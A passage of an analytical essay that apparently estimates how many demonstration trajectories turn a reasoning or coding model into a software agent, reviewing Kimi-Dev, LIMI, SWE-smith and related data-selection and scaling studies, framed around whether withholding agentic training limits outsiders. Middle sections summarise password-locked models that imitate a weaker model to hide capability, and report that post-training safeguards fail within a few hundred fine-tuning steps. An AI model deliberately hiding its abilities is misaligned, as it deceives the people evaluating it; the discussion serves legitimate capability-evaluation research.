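That is also almost the same as its score with one patch in the agentless workflow. On a single attempt, agentic fine-tuning seems to have transferred an existing ability to a new format without adding much to it. The agent loop helped more when the model had several tries. As an agent, the model solved 74.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the workflow needed thirty attempts to reach 73.8%.

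### A factor of 48

The base version got its best pass@1 score from the full set of trajectories, which came to $1.5 \times 2^{28}$ tokens, or about 403 million. The final version matched that score with $2^{23}$ tokens, or about 8.4 million:

$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^{5} = 48$$

Counted in trajectories, that is 100 against 5,016, a factor of about 50.

Both figures are approximate because of the gaps between the subset sizes. The base version's $N$ is between 2,000 and 5,016 trajectories and the final version's is at most 100, so the true ratio could be anything above 20. If the base version's curve was nearly flat by 2,000 trajectories, a chance difference of two points could also have changed which subset gave its best score.

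Yang and colleagues also looked at where the extra successes came from. After fine-tuning on all 5,016 trajectories, they ran each version three times on the 500 tasks. Another model, Kimi K2, labeled every turn by stage. They used the labels to find the point after an agent finished its first fix but before it reran its test, and graded the code at that point as if the agent had submitted it.

The agent trained from the base version had a correct fix in 484 of its 1,500 runs at that point and in 578 at the end, a gain of 94 that brought its resolve rate to about 38.5%. The agent trained from the final version went from 605 to 718, a gain of 113 that brought its rate to about 47.9%.

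The final version solved 140 more runs than the base version, and 121 of those gains were there before the agent had seen whether its fix worked. Feedback helped both agents to a similar degree, turning about 9% of the base version's initially failing runs into successes and about 13% of the final version's. The earlier training mostly improved skill at finding and fixing bugs, with a smaller gain in recovering from a wrong first attempt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement is coarse, since the later gains also include the effect of writing tests.

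One task illustrates the smaller gain. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that `Symbol` objects had acquired an internal dictionary, `__dict__`, that they should not have. A Python class can prevent this by declaring `__slots__`, but only if every parent class does too. The user guessed that "some parent class" had stopped doing so but didn't name it. In the agentless workflow, the final version never found the right file in 40 attempts and usually edited the file that defines `Symbol` instead.

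All four fine-tuned agents wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, then ran it again after their first fix and found that the fix had failed. Only the agent trained from the final version went on to fix the bug. It tried a one-line command to inspect the parent classes, got a syntax error, and wrote the check into a file instead. The output showed that a class called `Printable` had no `__slots__`, and the agent added the missing line.

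The agents also differed in how long they kept making progress. Yang and colleagues capped the number of turns at various levels and measured the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The base version's agent gained little beyond about 50 turns. The mid-trained version's levelled off at around 60 and the reasoning version's at around 70, while the final version's was still improving past 70. Long practice at checking its own reasoning in text may have helped the model keep working usefully over many turns. The same pattern may hold on longer tasks, but these runs stopped at 100 turns and most of the bugs would take an engineer less than an hour to fix.

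### Domain training and reasoning

The mid-trained version lagged behind both later versions before any agentic fine-tuning and after a single update step, but it had caught up by 200 trajectories, or about 17 million tokens. If the skill came mainly from learning to reason at length, the reasoning version should have needed far fewer trajectories than the mid-trained one. On this measure, the long chains of thought and the reinforcement learning reduced the number of trajectories needed by at most a couple of hundred, and the 150 billion tokens of mid-training account for most of the factor of 48.

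A model that reasons well about mathematics but has read little about how programmers repair large projects might therefore need many more trajectories than Kimi-Dev did. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the mid-training data included about 10 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning about which files to edit, so the mid-trained version had already practiced some reasoning before the stage meant to introduce it.

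The scores before any fine-tuning were also a poor guide to $N$. Without fine-tuning, the reasoning version did better in the harness than the final version. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had tied the final version too closely to the agentless prompt format. But after fine-tuning, the final version was the better starting point in nearly every setting.

The other half of the 20 billion synthetic tokens is a more serious complication, because it simulated an agent working on a repository. The simulated agent could open, search and edit files, but it could not run anything, because most of the repositories had no working environment. The team had a Qwen model explore each repository to find the files that needed changing. They then converted human programmers' commits into a trajectory, using each commit message as the agent's reasoning and each code change as its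 action. They also made the simulated agent open some irrelevant files and inserted remarks concluding that those files didn't need changing.

Counting repetition, this material made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. All three later versions were trained on it, unlike the base version, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from ordinary bug fixes and how much from what was in effect agentic training.

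Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, ran a comparison at NVIDIA that bears on this. They took a model with 30 billion parameters and mid-trained it in two ways on 100 billion tokens. One blend was purely natural data, such as whole repositories, pull requests and build logs. In the other, agent trajectories made up about a tenth. They then gave both models, and the original, identical supervised fine-tuning on data focused on agents. These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three attempts:

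| Starting model | After 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Mid-training on natural data only | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| Mid-training with trajectories | 57.9% | 63.5% |

After the longer fine-tuning, natural data alone added 0.8 points, well within the noise, and adding trajectories raised the gain to 3.8 points. This suggests that the simulated trajectories may have accounted for much of the effect in Kimi-Dev. If so, a developer who filtered them out would leave outsiders with a larger $N$.

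However, even the shorter fine-tuning that Singhal and colleagues used was about 80 times larger than Kimi-Dev's full set of 5,016 trajectories. After that much training, all three models had seen plenty of agentic examples, so any early advantage from natural code data could have disappeared. Singhal and colleagues' trajectories were also more realistic, with real tool results. They trained only on the agent's own turns, because also training on the tool results gave worse models. The Kimi-Dev group trained on both. Kimi-Dev's simulated data was therefore probably less useful per token, though there was four times as much of it.

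Other developers have also found that training on agentic data before the main fine-tuning helps. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues for using large and varied trajectory data at this stage to build a foundation that later agent training can refine more efficiently. According to Singhal and colleagues, that project matched Kimi-Dev's performance with fewer than half as many mid-training tokens. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that agentic performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agentic mid-training tokens. Much of the gain came within the first 34 billion tokens, and the full 340 billion added a little over 6%. These projects were trying to build the best agent they could, so the amounts of data they used are weak evidence of the minimum needed to turn a reasoner into a usable agent. But the projects make it likely that many new open models will already have had agentic training,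 even where their developers describe the later stages as ordinary coding or reasoning work.

### Reasoners that leave their tools alone

Reasoning training helped Kimi-Dev slightly, but Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a case where such training was a hindrance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, they studied much smaller models, with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems that a model can solve by thinking or by writing and running Python code.

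In one experiment, reinforcement learning started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It scored well from the beginning but hardly ever ran code. As training went on, the average number of tool calls fell towards zero, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a limit. This is probably because the method compares attempts at the same problem, so the bonus has no effect when none of them uses a tool.

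The model could use tools. Models of this kind called a search engine when a question depended on facts they didn't know. On mathematics, they had a habit of solving problems without tools, and reinforcement learning strengthened that habit.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on about 3,000 recorded runs with real tool use before starting reinforcement learning again. This time it used the tools and improved much more. But it only matched a model of the same size that had learned to follow instructions and had no habit of long reasoning. The reasoning model had to stop overthinking as well as learn to use tools, and Yu and colleagues think having to unlearn overthinking cancelled its head start.

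A model can score much lower in an agent loop than its reasoning ability would suggest. The instruction-tuned model solved 47.4% of the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by written reasoning alone, but only 16.3% when given tools without agentic training. Fine-tuning on 3,000 recorded runs taught it to work in the new format but raised its score only to 29.8%, still well below its score without tools. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 68%.

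Part of the difference from Kimi-Dev comes from the tasks. A model can answer a mathematics problem without using a tool, but an agent on SWE-bench has to open and edit files to submit a fix. The models in the mathematics experiments were also far smaller and had weaker skills to draw on. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that better reasoning always means a smaller $N$, because a stronger reasoner may have more to unlearn on tasks where thinking competes with acting.

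### Size and initiative

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agency comes with size alone, as some earlier abilities of language models seemed to. Their task demands more initiative than fixing a reported bug. They gave each model a large database, tools for querying and analysing it, and an instruction to study one patient, one person's fitness-tracker data or one company. With no question to answer and no limit on the number of turns, the model had to decide what was worth looking at and when to stop. Another model then checked its findings against a list of facts that experts had confirmed the data could support.

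Within the Qwen2.5 family, which was not trained for agentic tasks, a tenfold increase in parameters improved accuracy by less than 3%, and smaller models did better in several settings. Versions that accepted longer inputs did not reliably explore for more turns either.

The next generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, explored for more turns on the hospital and company data, although only 3 to 4 billion of their parameters are active at a time. They also seemed better at judging when to stop. Liu and colleagues measured the probability that a model would end its investigation after each turn, and found that it fluctuated in Qwen2.5 but rose steadily in the newer models as evidence accumulated.

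They conclude that systematic training for reasoning and agency, from pretraining onwards, matters much more than scale. Their evidence against scale is good, but it can't separate the effects of reasoning training from those of agentic training, because the newer models had more of both, as well as different data and a different architecture. The comparison doesn't include a strong reasoner with its agentic training withheld, which would fall between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

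Another of their experiments suggests that reasoning and acting can trade off, much as Yu and colleagues found. When they made Qwen3-Next reason for longer at each turn, its investigations of company data shrank from about 28 turns to 12. The accuracy of its final reports rose from 31.1% to 37.3%, but the accuracy of the observations it made along the way fell from 45.6% to 36.4%. On hospital data, neither score changed by a full point.

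The same model usually did much better when Liu and colleagues turned each item on the checklist into an explicit question. So choosing what to investigate is partly a separate ability from carrying out a given investigation. SWE-bench tests only the ability to carry one out, because the bug report supplies the goal, so Kimi-Dev's small $N$ doesn't show how much training would give a model initiative.

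### Drawing out a skill and creating one

Kimi-Dev's factor of 48 fits two explanations. The final version might already have had most of an agent's skills, hidden by an unfamiliar format, or it might have learned new skills unusually quickly. Two controlled experiments on other abilities show what each explanation would look like, because the researchers knew which abilities the model already had before fine-tuning.

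In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do its best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they made a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitate the answers of a 1-billion-parameter one. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning without the password.

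On tasks with long written answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. The model can probably learn much less about what it should be doing from a one-letter answer than from a page of working. Demonstrations from one subject area also restored performance in others, sometimes even when each area had its own password.

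But when the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, fine-tuning recovered only part of the skill, no matter how many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It often worked, but only if the locked model still occasionally produced a reasonable answer. It failed when the model had learned to output random tokens, because there were no good answers to reinforce.

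Hiding a skill by fine-tuning might leave it unnaturally easy to recover, so the researchers repeated the experiment with tiny models that they trained from scratch in the locked state. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the researchers had first trained the models to do the tasks especially well, so the hidden behaviour may have been easier to recover than a skill that a model has learned incidentally.

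O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) studied the opposite case, where the model had never learned the material. They removed documents that touched on dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about the removed topics.

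O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same topics. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, the filtered models were still resistant to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining generally fail within several hundred steps. One that the team tested soon stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which suggests that it had only hidden the knowledge.

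One weakness of the filtered models was that they could still answer correctly when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Filtering had removed the stored knowledge but not the general ability to use information.

### Where agentic skill lies

The failed attempt to restore the biology knowledge used 305 million tokens, which is comparable to Kimi-Dev's full training set at about three-quarters of its size. Kimi-Dev's final version passed the base version's best result after training on 8.4 million tokens, about 3% of the amount used in the failed attempt. On this evidence, the final version's agentic skill was much closer to a hidden skill than to missing knowledge.

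However, training did more than unlock a skill Kimi-Dev already had. A password-locked model recovers most of its performance after one or two demonstrations and improves little after that. Kimi-Dev's final version reached roughly 38% with 100 trajectories, an estimate based on the base version's results, and needed the other 4,900 to reach 48.6%. The first 100 probably taught it the habits of working in a harness. The later gains look more like ordinary learning, with performance improving slowly as data increased.

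The base version came closer to the filtered models. Given the same 403 million tokens of trajectories, it still ended about nine points behind. It mainly lacked skill at finding and fixing bugs, which the final version had gained from 150 billion tokens of mid-training and the stages after it. No practical amount of agentic fine-tuning seems likely to make up for that much missing training.

A developer who withheld agentic training would still do most of the expensive training. A company that wants a model to answer hard programming questions needs it to understand large codebases, and that understanding carries over when someone runs the model in an agent loop. The main reason for caution about this conclusion is that Kimi-Dev's mid-training included synthetic trajectories.

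But filtering could not easily remove agentic skill the way it removed biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues could remove a topic because its documents are fairly distinct from other text. The skills of a software agent are spread through ordinary text about programming, such as bug reports, commit histories and forum threads in which people try something, report the error and try again. Removing all of that would badly damage the model's ability to program. Agent logs are easier to identify, but Singhal and colleagues report that pretraining collections usually contain almost none, so filtering them out at that stage would change little. It would matter in mid-training and fine-tuning.

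The weakness in the filtered models suggests the same conclusion. Much of what an agent needs to know to fix a particular bug is in the repository, and the harness adds it to the prompt as the agent opens files and runs tests. A model that makes good use of text in its prompt can make up for a lot of missing knowledge, provided that it looks for the information it needs.

Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the capability itself. Under that definition, a reasoner that fails in every harness has no agentic skill, even if a few hours of fine-tuning would give it some. They note that the definition leaves out abilities that people with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning and then exploit. For an open-weight model, $N$ is the more useful quantity, and for software repair it can be as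 low as a hundred trajectories when the starting model already knows how to fix bugs. Initiative may be different. A tenfold increase in size barely improved open-ended exploration in Qwen2.5, so there is much less reason to think that a model without agentic training has that ability in latent form.

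## How few demonstrations are enough

The final version of Kimi-Dev became a useful software agent after about 100 trajectories, but it was a single model with an unusual training history. Other groups have fine-tuned agents on anywhere from 78 to more than 200,000 trajectories, and some argue that the number hardly matters if the examples are good. Their results suggest that a few hundred examples can turn a model that programs well into a mediocre agent. Making it a good agent takes far more data, unless the model had already learned to act as an agent.

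### From 500 trajectories to 5,000

In 2023, FireAct fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 500 trajectories in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered questions using a search tool. The 7-billion-parameter version improved by 77%, in relative terms, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. AgentTuning, from the same year, mixed 1,866 GPT-4 trajectories from six kinds of task with ordinary instruction data. Its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-3.5 on kinds of agent task it had not been trained on.

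*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used 491 trajectories from 294 tasks to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's code-focused version of Qwen2.5, to repair software. The SWE-Gym group also trained on random subsets of the data, and the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose consistently with subset size, especially for the 32-billion-parameter model.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) extended this curve. The 14-billion-parameter model began to level off at about 800 trajectories, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving. The group also tested whether the tasks had to come from real bug reports. Training on 400 trajectories from synthetic tasks gave a resolve rate of 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for 400 from real tasks. Real bug reports with working tests are scarce, but programs can generate synthetic tasks in almost any quantity, so this result removed one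 of the main limits on the supply of training tasks.

In the SWE-smith project, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the 5,016 Claude 3.7 Sonnet trajectories that the Kimi-Dev group later reused. They also ran a smaller experiment to compare their tasks with earlier ones at equal size. For this they took 500 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the kind of teachers that SWE-Gym had used. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) went further, with 8,209 successful trajectories. All of these projects started from the same model, which makes their results on SWE-bench Verified easier to compare:

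| Training data | Trajectories | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.8% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith, small run | 500 | 28.2% |
| R2E-Gym | about 3,300 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith, full run | 5,016 | 40.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | 8,209 | 38.0% |

The first 500 SWE-smith trajectories raised the score by about 21 points, and another 4,500 added only 12 more, even though the larger set came from a better teacher. But the number of trajectories doesn't fully explain the scores. Two projects that each used nearly 500 trajectories ended almost eight points apart, and Skywork-SWE did slightly worse than SWE-smith despite using over 60% more data. The harnesses and tasks also differed.

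The starting model matters too. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder reached only 15.2% after about 2,000 SWE-smith trajectories. Kimi-Dev's base version, with 72 billion parameters, trained on the same 5,016 trajectories as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and scored slightly lower, at about 38.5%. The smaller model probably did as well because Alibaba had trained it much more heavily on code, which fits the evidence from Kimi-Dev's own versions.

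### The shape of the curve

To see how the score depends on the count alone, researchers have to keep the model, the teacher and the harness fixed and change only the number of trajectories. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports such an experiment. A model with 7 billion parameters resolved 13.0% of the tasks after 574 trajectories and 22.8% after 16,639. On an ordinary graph, a curve like this rises steeply at the left and then looks almost flat. If each doubling of the data adds the same number of points, the curve becomes a straight line on a graph whose horizontal axis marks doublings:

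$$S(M, n) \approx S(M, n_0) + b \log_2 \frac{n}{n_0}$$

Here $n_0$ is some amount of data at which the score is already known, and $b$ is the number of points that each doubling adds. Going from 574 to 16,639 trajectories takes about 4.9 doublings and adds 9.8 points, so $b$ is about 2. Solving for the number of trajectories gives

$$N(M, s) \approx n_0 \cdot 2^{(s - S(M, n_0))/b}$$

so $N$ grows exponentially with the target score. Pushing the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.8% to 30% would take about 3.6 more doublings, or roughly 200,000 trajectories, if the line continued that far.

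The larger models in SWE-Dev improved more sharply. The two SWE-smith runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B imply that $b$ is about 3.6, though this figure is rough because the runs used different teachers. Each ten-point gain requires 32 times as much data if $b$ is 2, but only about 7 times as much if $b$ is 3.6.

*daVinci-Env* (2026) gives better evidence of a straight-line trend than two data points can. The researchers tested models of 32 and 72 billion parameters in two harnesses each, plotted the resolve rate against the logarithm of the number of training steps, and fitted a straight line to each of the four curves. The correlations were between 0.88 and 0.97, so a straight line is a reasonable summary over the range they tested. The trend must eventually fail, because no model can resolve more than 100% of the tasks, and the flaws in SWE-bench Verified probably put the actual limit well below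 that.

An outsider satisfied with a 25% resolve rate therefore needs a few hundred trajectories for a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while one who wants 60% may need a hundred times as many or more. Whether withholding agentic training protects anyone depends on which of these agents would be dangerous. A better starting model needs fewer trajectories to reach any given resolve rate. For example, the earlier training of Kimi-Dev's final version helped as much as doubling the number of trajectories more than five times.

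### Seventy-eight examples

LIMI seems to contradict this. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 78 trajectories that averaged 42,400 tokens. Its average score on AgencyBench, a test built from long software and research projects, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. When they instead fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples from a public collection of coding runs, it reached only 47.8%. Their paper describes the difference between the two fine-tuned versions as a 53.7% improvement, which is a relative figure for a gap of about 26 percentage points.

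The starting model, GLM-4.5, had already learned to act as an agent. Its developers built it for agentic work as well as for reasoning and coding, and its tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time. Before any fine-tuning, it scored highest of the models Xiao and colleagues tested on AgencyBench, well ahead of Kimi K2 at 24.1%. LIMI therefore measures how many examples it takes to improve a strong agent, and a model whose developer withheld agentic training could need many more.

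AgencyBench is also small, with ten tasks such as writing a chat program in C++ or answering complicated questions about basketball players' careers. Each task is a chain of subtasks of increasing difficulty, and the agent gets up to three rounds at each query. The reported score averages three overlapping measures: how many of the requirements work after the first response, how often the agent succeeds within three rounds, and how many rounds it has left over. If each task were a single pass or fail, a score of 45% on ten tasks would have a standard error of about 16 points. The subtasks make the score more precise than that, but they build on each other, so one early mistake can make an agent fail several of them.

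Xiao and several of his co-authors also built AgencyBench. The same group wrote SII CLI, the harness they used to record the training trajectories and run the test. Many of the research queries in the training set come from the group's own papers, including one on how well language models follow people's changing mental states and another on searching for datasets. In one of the ten test tasks, the agent has to compare language models on the dataset about mental states, and in another it has to find datasets that meet complicated requirements. This doesn't mean that the model saw the answers, but it had practised on work much like the test, in the same program.

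Fine-tuning on two of the three comparison sets made GLM-4.5 worse than it was with no fine-tuning. It scored 36.7% after 7,610 web-browsing examples and 29.2% after 260 examples from another coding collection. The most likely explanation is that these examples taught habits suited to a different harness or different tasks. The 78 well-matched examples beat 10,000 badly matched ones, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples' quality from that of their similarity to the test.

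Results on other benchmarks support this reading. Xiao and colleagues ran the models on seven further tests of customer service, programming, data science and scientific computing. Their published average makes the improvement look large because it also includes the AgencyBench scores. Without them, GLM-4.5 averages 42.1% and LIMI 45.6%. The model trained on 260 examples averages 43.5%, though it scored far below the original GLM-4.5 on AgencyBench.

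The SII CLI harness seems to have lowered GLM-4.5's scores. Without it, the model averaged 48.7% on the same seven tests before fine-tuning, more than six points higher than with it. With the harness, LIMI recovered about half of that loss. Without the harness, fine-tuning raised the average by only about a point, and the score on one of the customer-service tests fell from 52.6% to 49.1%. Much of what the 78 examples taught was probably how to work inside SII CLI.

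The smaller GLM-4.5-Air gained 17 points on AgencyBench from the same 78 examples, while GLM-4.5 gained 28. People who worry about an overhang expect the same small amount of training to add more to a stronger model, as it did here. But GLM-4.5 also began with more agentic ability, and with only ten tasks, noise could account for some of the difference.

A direct test of the Agency Efficiency Principle would train one model on 78, 780 and 7,800 examples from the same pool. The group could have run this experiment, since it had written several thousand queries from GitHub pull requests and used only 18 of them. LIMI is good evidence that a capable agent adapts quickly to a new harness and a particular style of work, but poor evidence about $N$ for a model that has never acted as an agent.

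### Fewer and better

Several groups have since tested whether careful selection helps, most of them on larger and more independent benchmarks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by the CodeArts Model Team, most resembles LIMI in its approach. The team collected runs on real GitHub issues and filtered them in two stages. A simple statistical model scored each run on features such as how often its tool calls worked and how many tokens it used, and discarded the unpromising runs. A language model then cut the remaining runs into segments and graded each from 1 to 10. Training counted only the tokens that the filter rated as valuable.

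This left 752 examples in Python. The team fine-tuned four models, tested each on SWE-bench Verified, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs:

| Starting model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Filtered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

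Filtering beat ordinary fine-tuning every time. But it raised the two strongest models' original scores by only about two points, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered them slightly. The team suspects that these models are close to the benchmark's ceiling.

As with LIMI, most of the large gain for Qwen3-Coder-30B may be an existing skill reappearing in an unfamiliar format. The CodeArts team's 752 examples brought the model to 43.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that accepts only a single line of shell commands in each response. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 51.6% in OpenHands, a popular open-source harness, without further training. The CodeArts team also reports that after training the model more often wrote commands that ran, and more often finished and submitted its work.

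Small training sets can also supply missing knowledge. The team fine-tuned GLM-4.7 on 924 examples of ArkTS, a language Huawei developed for phone applications that has little public code. The share of the model's projects that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Most of the earlier failures came from a few rules that distinguish ArkTS from the related, better-known TypeScript, such as a ban on the type `any`. GLM-4.7 was already a capable agent, and it mostly learned a short list of facts about the language.

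The paper's main claim is that carefully chosen trajectories draw out agentic ability efficiently when the starting model already understands code and can use tools. Withholding agentic training leaves the understanding of code in place but removes much of the ability to use tools.

*From Patches to Trajectories*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, studies what makes a trajectory worth imitating. For each bug, they work backwards from a human developer's fix to a map of the facts and milestones that lead to the solution, then let a teacher model attempt the bug without seeing the fix. At each stage they keep the shortest stretch of the teacher's work that makes real progress on the map. With 1,800 tasks from SWE-Gym, this raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by up to 10.8 points and made the agent about 15% cheaper to run. They also compared training sets of equal size, so the improvement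 didn't come from having more data.

*SWE-Prime* (2026) applies a similar idea to runs that have already passed their tests. It selects a subset based on the quality of the process and the result, and on how well the subset represents all the runs, then picks out the segments most worth learning. Models trained on the subset outperformed those trained on every successful run by up to 24.2% in relative terms, a gain that would raise a 40% resolve rate to almost 50%.

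Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained command-line agents to imitate the opening part of each run and varied how long that part was. Agents trained on short openings tended to stop too early, and those trained on very long ones tended to continue when they should have stopped. Results improved when they trained first on short openings and then only on continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned high probability. Training on half of the long data, chosen this way, produced 122 successful attempts, compared with 110 from training on all of it.

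Selection helps outside software as well, though the effect is smaller. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model that can read images, on 6,196 trajectories in which an agent answers questions about pictures by searching for information. Its average accuracy on four tests rose from 44.7% to 48.4%. Removing steps that contributed nothing to the final answer, such as failed searches, before training raised accuracy to 50.0% instead. Deleting steps more aggressively left the model at 44.3%, no better than before training, because it learned to cite facts from the deleted steps.

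Training on 6,196 examples raised the reasoning model's accuracy by at most five points, but it made the model's runs much shorter. An average run took about 42 messages before training, 24 after ordinary fine-tuning and 16 after training on the pruned runs. In software repair, the gains from a similar number of examples were six times as large, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from that field.

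### Hundreds of thousands

While some groups were shrinking their training sets, others were building much larger ones. The most systematic of these efforts is *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The team ran more than 100 controlled experiments, most using an 8-billion-parameter model and 10,000 trajectories each, before assembling a final set of 100,000 trajectories.

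One of these experiments shows that the number of trajectories can mean little on its own. It compared 95 ways of producing tasks, using 10,000 trajectories each time. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks moved the score by up to 30 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks in fields from system administration to biology, scores ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%, so 10,000 trajectories of the wrong kind left the model with almost no measurable ability on this test. The same caution applies to LIMI's comparison with 10,000 examples, since a large set is a strong baseline only if its tasks suit the test.

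Raoof and colleagues also extended the set from about 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories in two ways. When they recorded more runs of the same tasks, performance stopped improving. When they had a language model rewrite some of the tasks to give the agent more varied instructions, the larger set added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The model produced more than 21,000 different descriptions from only 997 underlying problems. The line on the logarithmic graph evidently keeps rising only while the data keeps adding variety, and rewording existing problems can add enough.

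After training on all 100,000 trajectories, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 resolved 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and averaged 44.8% over seven agentic benchmarks. The best earlier model with publicly available training data averaged 40.9%.

Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages and used them to fine-tune three 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In OpenHands, the general instruction-following model improved from resolving 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified to 56.0%, and the reasoning model improved from 22.0% to 51.8%. The coding model started at 51.6% and reached about 60% after training on the whole collection.

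The general and coding versions differ mainly in the extra training that Alibaba gave the coding version, so comparing them is useful for thinking about withholding. They began almost 30 points apart. After both had trained on the same portion of the collection, they were one point apart in OpenHands (56.0% and 57.0%) and about seven apart in SWE-agent, the other harness that Ahmad and colleagues used. A large public dataset had made up for most of what Alibaba had left out of the general model. The general model may well have had some agentic training too, so it is an imperfect test of withholding.

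More data kept helping beyond that point, but slowly. Another project, Scale-SWE, fine-tuned the same general model on about 71,000 Python trajectories from 25,000 pull requests. Ahmad and colleagues measured the resulting model at 59.2%, three points above their own, which they trained on about 24,000 trajectories from 4,500 pull requests.

They also found that failed runs are worth keeping. Only 65,244 of their trajectories, a little under a third, ended in a working fix. Training on all of them gave 58.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while training on only the successes gave 55.3%. On a version of the test in other programming languages, keeping the failures helped by seven points or more. Some of the benefit may come from size, since the full set was about three times as large. The result is still consistent with the work on selection, because Ahmad and colleagues had already thrown out runs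 with malformed tool calls, empty patches, or attempts to find the answer in the project's history. In *SWE-Prime* too, passing the tests is not enough reason to imitate a run. The quality of a run's steps seems to matter more than whether it ended in a working fix.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the clearest example of what accumulating data can do. In December 2024, SWE-Gym brought it to 20.6% with 491 trajectories. SWE-Hero, a 2026 NVIDIA project, brought it to 62.2% with trajectories from a collection of about 300,000 that involved no running of code and 13,000 that did. The model's public weights had not changed in the meantime, but the supply of demonstrations and people's understanding of how to use them had improved. Anyone who had judged the model's potential from the first fine-tuned version would have underestimated it by about 40 points, although contamination could account for part of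 the later scores.

### What the number of trajectories hides

Nearly every study here depends on a teacher that is already a good agent. GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations in 2023, Claude and GPT-4o supplied them for SWE-smith, and GPT-5 supplied them for LIMI. Each of these models went through expensive training before it could record a useful run, and the demonstration counts, such as LIMI's 78, don't include that training.

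A student also tends to end up behind its teacher. The SWE-smith model resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 58.2% in the same harness. The best student trained by Ahmad and colleagues reached 61.7%, while the teachers they used score 80.2% and 72.0%. In the experiments with password-locked models, demonstrations from a mediocre teacher recovered only part of a hidden skill. A strong reasoner could therefore remain well below its potential if only weak agents were available to teach it.

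The strongest agent isn't always the best teacher, however. Raoof and colleagues compared several teachers on the same tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex performed best on Terminal-Bench, but its students did about 5% worse there than students of GLM-4.7, an older open model. One possible reason is that GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories contain less of its reasoning. R2E-Gym found that including an agent's written thoughts in its trajectories made a large difference to the student.

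This weakens any attempt to control the supply of demonstrations. Companies that sell access to closed models can try to stop customers from recording runs for training. But GLM-4.7 has open weights, and so do both teachers Ahmad and colleagues used, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Nobody can withdraw those weights, so outsiders would still have teachers even if every company stopped selling access to its agents.

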